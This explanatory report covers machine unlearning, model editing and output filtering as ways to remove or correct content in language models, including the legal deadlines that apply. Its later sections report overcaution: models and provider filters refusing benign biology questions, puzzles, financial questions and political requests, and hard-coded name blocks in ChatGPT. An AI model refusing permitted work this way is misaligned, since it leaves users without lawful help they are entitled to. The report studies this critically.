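Retraining starts from random weights, so documents that the developer has deleted from the dataset cannot influence the result.

Nobody can confirm this by comparing the old weights with the new ones. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data also end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define success through probabilities. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the full dataset, $d$ the data to remove and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

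$$P[U(A(D), D, d) \in S] = P[A(D \setminus d) \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible models. In words, the procedure must produce each kind of model exactly as often as training without $d$ would. Retraining meets this definition automatically, since it is the right-hand side.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports in unusual detail what such a run requires. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to go from the start of training to the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think, a language model with 32 billion parameters. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $2.75 million.

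The largest commercial models cost far more to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The smaller figure is more relevant here because a company can retrain a model without repeating its experiments. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023.

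More money does not always make retraining faster. The research group Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs would not make economic sense. On that trend, a run finishing at the end of 2026 would take roughly seven months, but this estimate is very uncertain.

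A developer can save much of this time if the data was added late in training. Pre-training took about 47 of Olmo 3's 56 days. If the unwanted text was only among the fine-tuning examples, the developer could go back to the saved pre-trained model and repeat the last nine days or so. A web page about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would most likely have been added during pre-training, so OpenAI would have to start from the beginning.

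Companies train new models anyway, so the cheapest way to remove data by retraining is to leave it out of the next model. OpenAI offered roughly this to the complainant in Ireland. But new versions are not always trained from scratch. The Allen Institute made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 for another 21 days on 224 chips, so anything Olmo 3 learned in pre-training could still influence the new version.

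Retraining also removes only what the developer finds and decides to delete. Bogen and colleagues discuss a person who wants photographs of themselves removed. The request might or might not cover family pictures or pictures with the person in the background, and software that searches for faces will miss some of the photographs. Text has the same problem, as OpenAI acknowledged in the Irish case.

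### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which keeps the guarantee of full retraining but requires less retraining. The developer divides the dataset into shards, with each document in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. Within a shard, the program takes the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. The service responds to a query by combining the answers of all the models, for example by majority vote.

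When someone requests a deletion, the developer finds the shard that holds the document and returns to the last weights saved before training reached that document. Only the model trained on that shard needs retraining, and only from that point. With 20 equal shards, a single request takes at most a twentieth of the full training work. If Olmo 3 could be built this way, retraining would take less than three days instead of 56.

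The measured savings were smaller because several requests arrived together. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shoppers' purchase records | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 percentage points |
| Recognising house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 percentage points |
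| Classifying varied photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

On harder tasks, starting from a model already trained on other data could reduce the loss to about 2 points, but SISA then cannot remove anything that the earlier model learned.

Sharding saves time only with fewer than about three requests per shard. With 20 shards and 60 randomly distributed requests, the chance that a given shard is unaffected is $(19/20)^{60}$, or about 5%, so the developer has to retrain nearly all the shards.

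A provider cannot apply SISA to a model that it trained in the usual way, because each adjustment of the weights builds on the earlier ones, so no part of the model stays free of a given document. Bogen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 405B as a model that nobody can convert to SISA after training. A developer that saved copies of the weights during training could restart from the last one made before training reached the document. If the document occurred once, at a random point, this would avoid half the retraining on average.

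A developer could in theory use SISA for its next language model, but the product would probably be worse. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result of SISA as an ensemble of weak learners, meaning a group of models that each perform poorly alone. Much of a language model's ability comes from training on enormous amounts of text, and if that text were split among 20 models, each would get only a twentieth of it. The provider would also have to run all 20 models for every answer.

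### Approximate unlearning

The next step down is to accept a model that is statistically close to a retrained one. Researchers usually write this condition as

$$P[U(A(D), D, d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D \setminus d) \in S] + \delta$$

and require the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the probabilities may differ in proportion, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the condition becomes the exact definition. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, unlearning may produce a given kind of model at most about 10.5% more often than retraining would, apart from the allowance.

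Bogen and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind depend on particular mathematical assumptions and nearly all concern older kinds of machine learning, such as classifiers. Experiments cannot easily replace the proof for a large language model, because a researcher would have to retrain the model many times to estimate the probabilities.

Unlearning methods for language models mostly do something else. They continue the training of the existing model with a loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce, designed to penalise the unwanted text. A widely used example is negative preference optimisation (NPO), here with a second term that protects the model's other abilities:

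$$L(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The first term is an average over a "forget set" of prompts $x$ with unwanted answers $y$, such as the question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" paired with the murder story. The fraction compares the probability of the answer under the current weights $\theta$ with its probability in the original model, so it starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, the term starts at about 1.39. It falls to 0.19 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.002 at a thousandth. The term changes the weights less as the answer becomes less likely, and $\beta$ controls how quickly this effect shrinks.

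The second term is the normal training loss, averaged over a "retain set" of ordinary text. It rises if the model gets worse at predicting that text. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts.

An older method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training on the forget set. Its loss has no lower limit, so training can keep changing the weights long after the unwanted answer has almost disappeared, which can wreck the model.

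A low negative preference optimization (NPO) loss means that the model has become unlikely to give the targeted answers to the prompts used in unlearning. Neither term of the loss involves a model retrained without the data. NPO therefore suppresses the content, even though it changes the model's weights.

Three test sets from 2024 shaped research on removing content from trained models. TOFU contains facts about invented authors, which researchers teach to a model and then try to remove. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Researchers usually used such sets to check whether the model still gave the unwanted answers and whether it could still perform other tasks. Newer work also examines what happens to the model after the removal attempt.

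Compression is a serious problem for unlearning because it can erase the changes made to a model. To make a model smaller and cheaper to run, providers often quantize it, rounding each weight to one of a few levels. With 4 bits per weight, there are only 16 levels. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Rounding turns both numbers into 0.3, so the change is lost. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) counts this among the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it requires no clever prompts or further training. A provider could also undo its own correction by accident when compressing a model for use on phones.

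*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tests unlearning on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023. Results generally got worse after compression to 4 bits but changed little at 8 bits. This is because methods that protect a model's abilities make only small changes to its weights, and rounding erases them. Gradient ascent appeared to survive 4-bit compression, but only because it had already damaged the model so much.

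Several methods from 2026 resist compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that forgotten material did not consistently return at either 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a search for weights where all nearby values also suppress the unwanted text, so that the rounded weights still suppress it. The method needed to perturb only about 0.1% of the parameters.

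The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* had more mixed results after compression to 4 bits. Compression did not increase the model's recall of the Harry Potter books. On the news articles, its score for word-for-word recall rose from 1.10 to 5.79, and its score on questions about their content rose by almost half, from 19.37 to 28.80. The paper presents this as successful forgetting, which is reasonable for the articles' wording but less so for their content.

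Later training can also bring removed content back, and providers routinely train their models further. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a test suite for models that process images as well as text, includes a test of this called relearning. The tester trains the unlearned model on material related to the forgotten content, but not on the test answers. Any model could score better after this training, so the tester also gives it to a reference model that never had the forgotten data. If the unlearned model recovers consistently faster, it probably still contained traces of that data.

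The suite also includes probing, in which the tester fits a simple classifier to the model's internal values and checks whether the classifier can predict the forgotten answer from them. Because probing does not depend on what the model writes, a model could refuse every question about Holmen and still fail this test.

Much of this evidence comes from models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. OpenAI or ByteDance may have better methods than researchers have published, but a regulator would have no reason to assume so without seeing tests.

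### Changing one fact

Model editing tries to replace a false statement with a true one, whereas unlearning can at best remove it. Many editing methods build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), after looking for where a model retrieves a fact.

Researchers gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". On average, the model gave the correct next token a probability of 27%. When they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject ("Space Needle" in this example), the probability fell to about 8.5%. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring the original internal values in one place at a time. Restoring them in one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered nearly half of the lost probability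 on average. Within such layers, the effect came mostly from the feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token separately.

Meng and colleagues treat one weight matrix $W$ in this block as a lookup table. It receives a key $k$, a list of numbers that represents the subject, and returns a value $v = Wk$, which represents what the model associates with it. Write all existing keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. If $W$ fits these pairs as closely as possible, then

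$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

The editor wants a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns the value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible. So the task is to minimise the squared error $\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$ on condition that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The standard technique for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ for the condition and gives

$$\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

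Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat{W} - W)KK^T = \Lambda k_*^T$. With $C = KK^T$, this becomes

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

Putting this into the condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The numerator is the difference between the desired value and the current one. The change is "rank-one" because every column is a multiple of the single vector $\Lambda$. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

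In their main example, they edit the model to place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. For the key, they put each of 50 short random texts before "Space Needle" and average the numbers that reach the matrix at the last token of the name. For the value, they search for a vector that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the edit changes the tower's location but not what kind of thing the model describes it as. The formula then inserts the key and value into the matrix.

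A version with two-number keys shows the arithmetic. Suppose

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix now returns $(1, 1)$ for the Space Needle, so the gap is $(0, 2.5)$. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (1, 0.25)$, the denominator is 1.25 and $\Lambda = (0, 2)$. The new matrix is

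$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and it returns $(1, 3.5)$ for the Space Needle, as intended. But another subject with the key $(0, 1)$ used to get the value $(0, 1)$ and now gets $(0, 1.5)$. A third, with the key $(1, 0)$, used to get $(1, 0)$ and now gets $(1, 2)$. The edit has changed what the model associates with both, although nobody asked for that. The damage is smaller for $(0, 1)$ because $C$ indicates that existing keys use this direction more. Real keys contain thousands of numbers and so overlap less, but some overlap is hard to avoid.

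On 10,000 test facts, edited one at a time, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer in 99.8% of cases, up from 22.2% before editing.

ROME requires a subject, a relation and a single correct object, so it suits noyb's first complaint, which was about a wrong birth date. It does not suit Holmen's complaint, because the false claim that he murdered his sons has no correct object to replace it. The edit also depends on the subject's name. If someone asked which man from Trondheim had killed his sons, the question would not trigger the edit, and the model could still repeat the false claim.

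### Realistic tests and many edits

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested editing methods under conditions that match how people use chatbots. They took questions from three established collections, kept those that a model had answered wrongly, and tried to correct the answers by editing the model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six well-known methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in earlier work.

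The harder questions explain little of the difference, because scores also collapsed on the old test sets when the researchers changed the test method.

| | Usual laboratory test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question used for the edit | The question with instructions around it |
| Generation | The tester supplies the correct preceding tokens | The model continues from its own tokens |
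| End of the answer | Cut off at the length of the correct answer | Wherever the model stops |
| Score | Share of matching tokens | Another model judges the whole answer |

One question asks whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. In the laboratory test, if a model begins with a wrong first name, the tester still gives it "Horacio" before it has to produce "Coppola", which no user does.

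GRACE and WISE, two recent methods, often made the model give the correct answer and then continue with something false, which the cut-off hides. GRACE's score fell from 98.3% in the laboratory test to 1.2% in the realistic one, while the score for ROME, an older method, fell from 95.5% to 58.5%. This fault would matter in court, because a chatbot that says Holmen has no convictions and then describes him as a murderer has not corrected the error.

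These figures are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. A provider would have to make one correction after another to the same model. When Yang and colleagues did this, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. A model's internal values vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest directions carry millions of times more signal than the weakest. Ren and colleagues measure the relative effect of an edit in direction $k$ as

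$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $c_k$ is the distance by which the edit shifts the internal values, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the usual size of the signal over $n$ samples. If $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small shift swamps the signal. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number. The authors call this a falsifiable hypothesis. Larger distortions went with worse results for ROME and a related method, MEMIT, but showed no clear link for AlphaEdit, a newer method that holds up much better.

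The tests included a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the results after one edit and after many successive edits. SCR stores corrected facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

| Method | Corrected fact | Questions that depend on the corrected fact | Unrelated questions |
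|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36, then 1 | 18.0, then 0 | 3, then 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43, then 46 | 8.9, then 7.6 | 13.5, then 8 |
| SCR | 85, then 90 | 41.9, then 45.3 | 15.5, then 15.5 |

AlphaEdit kept its corrections over a long sequence of edits, but the model rarely applied them to related questions. For example, if a provider corrects the name of someone's spouse, the model should also change its answer about that spouse's marriage, and it usually did not. AlphaEdit also halved the model's already low score on unrelated questions. It did better on an ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which got 69.5% of corrected facts right in their original wording and 55.5% in a paraphrase.

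The loss of general ability depended on the editing method. After ten edits with ROME, the reasoning model lost an average of 2.7 points on mathematical tests, and after 100 edits its score was close to zero. With AlphaEdit it lost almost nothing, so a long sequence of edits does not necessarily destroy a model. Edited reasoning models could also produce the new fact and then, in their written reasoning, return to the old one or invent an explanation to reconcile the two.

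False stories often contain several errors about one person, as ChatGPT's story about Holmen did. AlphaEdit performed much worse when Ren and colleagues used it to edit events with several people and attributes instead of single facts. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents RoSE, a method for making several edits about the same subject. RoSE's overall score for following the edits was 64.9% after 40 consecutive edits on Qwen2.5-7B, one of Alibaba's models. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. This is an improvement for short sequences, but a score of about two-thirds might not satisfy a person who asked for a correction.

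Some researchers now correct a model's answers largely without relying on changes to its weights. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes a method that retrieves the corrected fact from a store, adds it to the query and lowers the probability of the model's original answer during generation. The paper reports better results than existing methods for long sequences of edits on three test sets.

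### What removal cannot guarantee

Even a perfect unlearning method would fail to meet some legal demands. Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The most important is that removing data from a model does not guarantee the suppression of related outputs.

A good example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. It is in effect a model retrained without Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse, which were not licensed this way. Yet it can still produce a recognisable Mickey when a user enters "Mickey Mouse", because the licensed images included people's own photographs of the character, for instance from Disney World. The developers could delete those photographs too. They would then have to decide whether to delete images of costumes, toys and other cartoon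 mice, and at some point they would be deleting many images that nobody had a right to have removed.

Deleting more of the training data and retraining can eventually remove Mickey Mouse from a model, but any model that can write telephone numbers can still write a particular person's number. If it produces the number by chance, without connecting it to its owner, it reveals very little. The person is harmed if the model links the number to their name, and removing every text that contains both makes this much less likely.

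Suppressing content in a model's outputs also cannot replace removing it from the model. If someone objects that a company trained on their medical records without permission, keeping the records out of its chatbot's answers does not address the objection.

Bogen and colleagues also warn against treating a model as equivalent to its outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a model without any data about a particular woman. A user then enters her age, address and other public details and asks about her health. The model may guess correctly because it has learned from data about many similar people. No change to the training data could have kept out the details the user supplied. A chatbot with web search can add such details by itself.

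Unlearning methods also do not control what people do with a model's output. Someone can use an accurate paragraph about where Holmen lives to harass him.

The last mismatch is that removal and suppression affect more than their target. Deleting a set of facts from the training data can change a model's answers to apparently unrelated questions, much as AlphaEdit's corrections did. A provider that satisfies one person's request may therefore make its model less accurate about someone else.

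### Methods and deadlines

The table lists each method, the legal demand it could satisfy, and the time the method would need. The times for unlearning and editing are rough and include some testing.

| Method | Demand it could satisfy | Within days | Within one month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Remove the data | No | No | Yes for a model like Olmo 3; no for the largest |
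| SISA | Remove the data | Yes, for a few requests, if the developer built the model this way | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Approximate unlearning | Stop producing the content, with some risk of its return | Possibly, with little testing | Yes | Yes, with tests of compression and further training |
| Model editing | State the truth about a simple fact | Yes, for a few facts | Yes, for a few facts | Still unreliable for thousands of facts |

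For a medium-sized model, the GDPR's extended limit of three months leaves enough time for retraining, but only if the developer starts almost at once. Suppose a company retrained a model like Olmo 3 continuously, with each 56-day run excluding the data of everyone who had requested removal before it began. This would cost about $18 million a year in computing. A person who made a request the day after a run started would wait up to 112 days for that run and the next one to finish, which exceeds the three-month limit.

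Fine-tuning and most unlearning methods would have left time for testing within China's abandoned three-month deadline, but none could have guaranteed its aim of stopping a model from generating the same content again.

Editing is the only one of these methods that could put a true statement into the weights of an existing model within days. A provider with a handful of complaints like the one about the birth date could reasonably try it, but one with thousands would have to make all the edits in the same model, where they can interfere with each other. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, supplying the correct facts in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged worked better than making many edits.

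## Can a provider block the output instead of changing the model?

A provider that runs its own service can usually filter out a known piece of illegal output within hours or days without changing the model's weights. That may satisfy a law that requires the provider to stop producing the content but tolerates some failures. But filters also block a good deal of lawful content, and they don't work on copies of the model that other people run.

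### Six places to intervene

Account limits apply before the user asks anything. The provider can suspend a user, cap the number of requests or reserve a feature for paying customers, as xAI did with Grok's image generator. These limits work best against people who set out to make illegal material, and would not have helped Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whose question was innocent.

An input filter checks the request before the model receives it. The simplest kind uses a keyword list and blocks any text that contains certain words. A more flexible kind uses a classifier, which scores each text or image based on examples that people have labelled, and blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Input filters suit cases where the problem is visible in the request, such as a request to undress someone in a photograph. The question "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" contains no sign of a problem, so an input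 filter could prevent the murder story only by blocking his name.

System instructions are text that the provider adds to every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. The provider could instruct the model to make no claims about Holmen's criminal record, and the change would take effect with the next request. Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise, because the model may not follow them. The instructions also take up space in the model's input, so a provider with thousands of complaints would have to look up and add only the relevant ones for each request.

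If the service can search the web, the provider can exclude a site that carries a false claim or favour sources it trusts. This helps only when the service runs a search.

Refusal training is the one measure here that changes the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on forbidden requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining. The model learns a general pattern, which helps it refuse forbidden requests that nobody anticipated but also leads it to refuse harmless ones that look similar.

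An output filter checks the answer with the same kinds of keyword lists and classifiers, so it has the advantage of examining the accusation itself. But the wording doesn't show whether the accusation is true, because a sentence about a real murderer's conviction looks just like the false one about Holmen. The provider can block a particular false claim after a complaint, but to block all false claims in advance, it would have to check claims against reliable sources.

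Output filters also have a timing problem, since chatbots usually display an answer while they are still producing it. The provider can hold the text back until the filter has checked it, which makes the service slower, or display it immediately and withdraw it if necessary. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that users of some Chinese chatbots could briefly see an answer before an error message replaced it. Under a duty of result, the provider has arguably broken the law as soon as the user can see the answer, even if it is later withdrawn.

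The times in the table are rough and assume that the provider already has the necessary software.

| Measure | Time to deploy | What it misses | Lawful content it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account limits | Minutes to hours | First offences, new accounts, illegal answers to innocent questions | Everything else the suspended person wanted to do |
| Keyword list | Minutes to hours | Paraphrases, other languages, words inside images, accusations by implication | News, history and namesakes that involve the same words |
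| Classifier | Hours for a new threshold, days or weeks for a new classifier | Languages and formats with few labelled examples, implied meaning | Medical, educational or journalistic material on the same subject |
| System instructions | Minutes to hours | Cases where the model doesn't follow them | Related questions that the model now treats too cautiously |
| Search sources | Hours | Answers produced without a search | Accurate pages on an excluded site |
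| Refusal training | Days to weeks | Unfamiliar wording and languages | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones |

Providers normally combine several of these measures, since one may catch what another misses. Determined users still get some forbidden content past all of them.

### The arithmetic of rare content

An accurate output classifier can still block far more lawful answers than illegal ones if illegal answers are rare. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a service's answers is illegal, and that the classifier catches 95% of illegal answers and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones. Among 10,000 answers, it blocks about 100 of the 9,999 lawful ones and has only one illegal answer to catch. On average, it blocks about 105 lawful answers for each illegal one it catches.

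More generally, let $p$ be the share of answers that are illegal, $c$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of lawful answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\frac{\text{lawful answers blocked}}{\text{illegal answers caught}} = \frac{f(1-p)}{c\,p}.$$

Raising the catch rate hardly changes the ratio, which would still be about 101 if the classifier caught 99% of illegal answers. The other two numbers affect it much more, as the table shows for a catch rate of 95%.

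| Illegal answers | Lawful answers wrongly flagged | Lawful answers blocked per illegal answer caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.05 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1.04 |

The last row is closer to an image tool that many people are misusing. In that case, the classifier blocks about as many lawful images as illegal ones, which most people would probably accept. The same classifier would be a nuisance on a general chatbot. At ten million answers a day, it would block about 100,000 lawful answers and still let 50 illegal ones through.

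A provider can block fewer lawful answers by sending flagged answers to a second, slower check. Suppose this check also recognises 95% of illegal answers and correctly releases 95% of lawful ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the first classifier's. The number of lawful answers blocked for each illegal one blocked then falls from 105 to about 5.5, but the share of illegal answers that get through nearly doubles, from 5% to just under 10%.

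### How often providers refuse lawful requests

Published false-refusal rates for current models range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending mainly on the subject. The older public tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of these tests on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that the models now rarely fail the classic ones.

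Specialists can have many benign requests refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology questions 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. These figures come from only 12 questions, asked five times each. Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1% of requests in the full test, but that test included requests that were not benign, so its low rate isn't necessarily good.

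Some blocks are hard to connect with any danger. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests models on puzzles hidden in stories. The provider's content filter stopped Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, although the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. GPT-6 Astra had no such blocks on the same puzzles. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), an output filter repeatedly stopped Anthropic's models from answering a question about a single word in a Michael Jackson song. Lyrics that the models quoted while working out the answer may have triggered it. If so, a copyright filter blocked output that almost certainly did not infringe copyright.

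Refusals can also depend on whom the user wants to criticise. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ran from Australia on ten commercial models. The models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism of countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material, so the difference isn't an unavoidable result of safety training. A company that trains one model for the whole world can easily end up applying one country's restrictions to users in another.

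### The names ChatGPT would not write

A rule about a single person affects far fewer answers than a general classifier, but it can make the service nearly useless for anything involving that name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever certain names came up. An Ars Technica report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter that cut off the model's output regardless of context. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024) lists five names that still triggered the error in early December: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI had just lifted the block on a sixth, David Mayer.

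The first case was probably that of Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct. ChatGPT generated false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days. In April 2023, before the deadline, OpenAI agreed to filter out the statements. This was a quick response to one man's complaint, and it would have met the GDPR's one-month deadline for an answer.

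But the filter blocked far more than the false statement. 404 Media found that typing Zittrain's or Turley's name anywhere in a request, even in the middle of a conversation, produced the error. A student could not get a summary of work on internet governance by Zittrain, who is a Harvard law professor. Because the filter checked only for the name, it also affected people who shared the mayor's name, so another Brian Hood could not have ChatGPT draft a CV with his name at the top.

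Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that the block affected only OpenAI's consumer apps and not the programming interface through which other companies use its models. A chatbot that another company had built on the same model could still have repeated the bribery story unless that company had added its own filter.

Web search is a less drastic remedy and apparently stopped the story about Holmen, but the service may still confuse two people with the same name.

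### Chinese chatbots and their downloadable models

Chinese providers have to block a wide range of political content, and several publish their models' weights. Outsiders can therefore see roughly which restrictions are in the weights and which are in the software around them.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in 100 conversations. With prompts in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five at most 2.8%. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, ChatGLM, was a version from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove it.

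Ablove and colleagues studied only blocks by the surrounding software, not refusals written by the models. In March 2025, they asked five chatbots 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. The table shows how many questions each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
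| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The totals don't show which questions the filters blocked. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input stage in both forms of Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter blocked two questions about disputed territory in English that Qwen usually answered in full in Chinese. The providers seem to have written separate rules for each language, so a correction in one would not automatically carry over to the other.

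Input filters nearly always blocked a question in all five runs or in none. Output filters were much less consistent, and only 29 of the 349 queries that triggered an output block did so in every run. This is to be expected, because an output filter reacts to the particular answer the model produces in that run. Output filters also block harmless answers. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping, but the service replaced the reply with a content warning.

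Such filters can interfere with ordinary business. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about companies' annual reports. Moonshot's own interface to Kimi K2.6 rejected 20 questions as "high risk", including eight about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai and six about Nintendo. The model answered all 20 when the testers sent them through an intermediary, so the rejections evidently did not come from its weights. Apart from those 20, the Chinese models refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts.

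A low rejection rate per document can still be a problem for long requests. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, with prompts of up to 1,024 random Wikipedia paragraphs. The filters rejected nearly all of the longest prompts. The paper traced the blocks on Kimi to three paragraphs, about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a purged Chinese intellectual and a Hong Kong activist. If three in 1,024 is typical, a request with 100 such paragraphs has about a 25% chance of containing one that the filter rejects. The error message did not indicate which paragraph was responsible.

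Some restrictions are also in the weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model avoided sensitive questions even when people ran it on their own computers, which they believe was a first. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but that three comparison models did not treat as unsafe. In 97% of cases, R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China instead of declining to answer. Training had often suppressed the underlying information without removing it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that R1's written reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than its final answers did on nearly all of 99 heavily censored topics.

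Filters seem to have done most of the blocking for DeepSeek's V3 model. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested a version of V3 through an intermediary and found that it refused questions sensitive in China no more often than matching questions about other countries. DeepSeek's own chatbot, running an earlier version of V3, had blocked more than a third of the queries that Ablove and colleagues tried. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different questions and different versions of V3.

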